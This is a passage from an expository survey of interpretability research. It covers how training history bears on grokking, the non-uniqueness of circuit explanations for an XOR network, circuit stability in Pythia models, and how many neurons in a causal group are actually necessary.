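Grokking therefore supports the opposing view of how the finished network works, and Saphra's view of how it came to work that way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually first derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know which frequencies to keep before they could compute restricted loss.

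#### What later work adds

Explanations based on training can lead to predictions that a description of the final weights does not. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit that differ in how efficiently they use weights. They correctly predicted two new effects: ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing when it trains on too little data, and semi-grokking, in which a network generalizes only partly. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that changing the size of the initial weights could cause or prevent grokking.

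A model's training history can also be misleading about what the trained model uses. Llama-2-7B still seemed to depend on the large values that remained after the removal of its rotary embeddings, even though those values looked like leftovers from rotary training.

*Training, learning and inference* (Wang, 2026) tests whether the training history of small language models helps predict how they will respond to the next update. Wang based the predictions on the current weights, the state of the Adam optimizer, how close each answer was to changing, and how the update would affect it. Adding information about earlier training did not consistently improve them. Wang concludes only that the current state already contains most of the effect of that history. This is unsurprising, because the training program computes each step from the current weights, optimizer state and batch. The evidence is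 limited to thirteen runs, but it fits the view that earlier training matters through what remains of it in the current state.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete set of interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of evidence. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behavior with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

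Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same output but have different intermediate values. For example, when both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "both" are true in the first method, while "A without B" and "B without A" are false in the second.

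Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways:

1. They listed the circuits, meaning parts of the network, that still computed XOR after they deleted everything else. They found 85 perfect circuits, and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average.
2. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

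Here the explanations vary while the weights stay fixed, unlike in the problem of equivalent weights, where many weight settings compute the same function.

The first search gives weaker evidence than it may seem to. If a circuit still works after the rest of the network is removed, that shows only that the circuit can compute XOR alone. The intact network might use several such circuits at once, or combine parts of them. The second search gives stronger evidence because it intervenes on the activations and still finds more than one algorithm.

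The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers widened from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger and perform many more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect would dominate in them.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model's behavior well enough for their purpose. Another response they discuss is to require stronger evidence, including a causal reason for omitting any part of the model from the explanation. In their experiments, simplicity was not enough to single out one explanation. They also raise the possibility that a unique explanation may sometimes be unattainable, as in mechanics, where the Lagrangian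 and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions.

#### Replies from larger models

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They used an automated method to extract 75 circuits, varying how common the tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

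Makou and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorized answer after another. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that the rules used different components, and the method found different circuits with different functions. An insensitive test is therefore unlikely to explain the negative result in Pythia, although the method could miss differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

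Their explanation is that the search method removes connections one by one and has to choose between redundant ones. Small changes in the data alter these choices without altering the computation. Keeping only the connections that appear in most repeated runs gives a more stable result.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the effects of different but defensible choices in analysis. It accepts Méloux and colleagues' premise, but reports that its own circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to test in each case whether two circuits represent one mechanism, by running each circuit on the inputs that produced the other.

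#### How much of a group is necessary

Interpretability researchers often change the activations of a selected group of neurons to show that the model's answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of such a group is necessary. The model was given questions that required two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model favour the intermediate answer, "Simba", over the correct one, "Scar".

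Replacing all 12 activations changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative, but simple arithmetic could explain it. Suppose each neuron can reduce the correct answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can reverse it, and a group of 12 contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 6.5, reversing it takes seven neurons, so a group of 12 cannot contain two separate sets.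 The effects of the neurons in the experiment were roughly additive, so finding two sufficient subsets need not mean that the model has two rival mechanisms.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a strong causal effect can be easy to misinterpret. In a model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to stay near their usual values, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.
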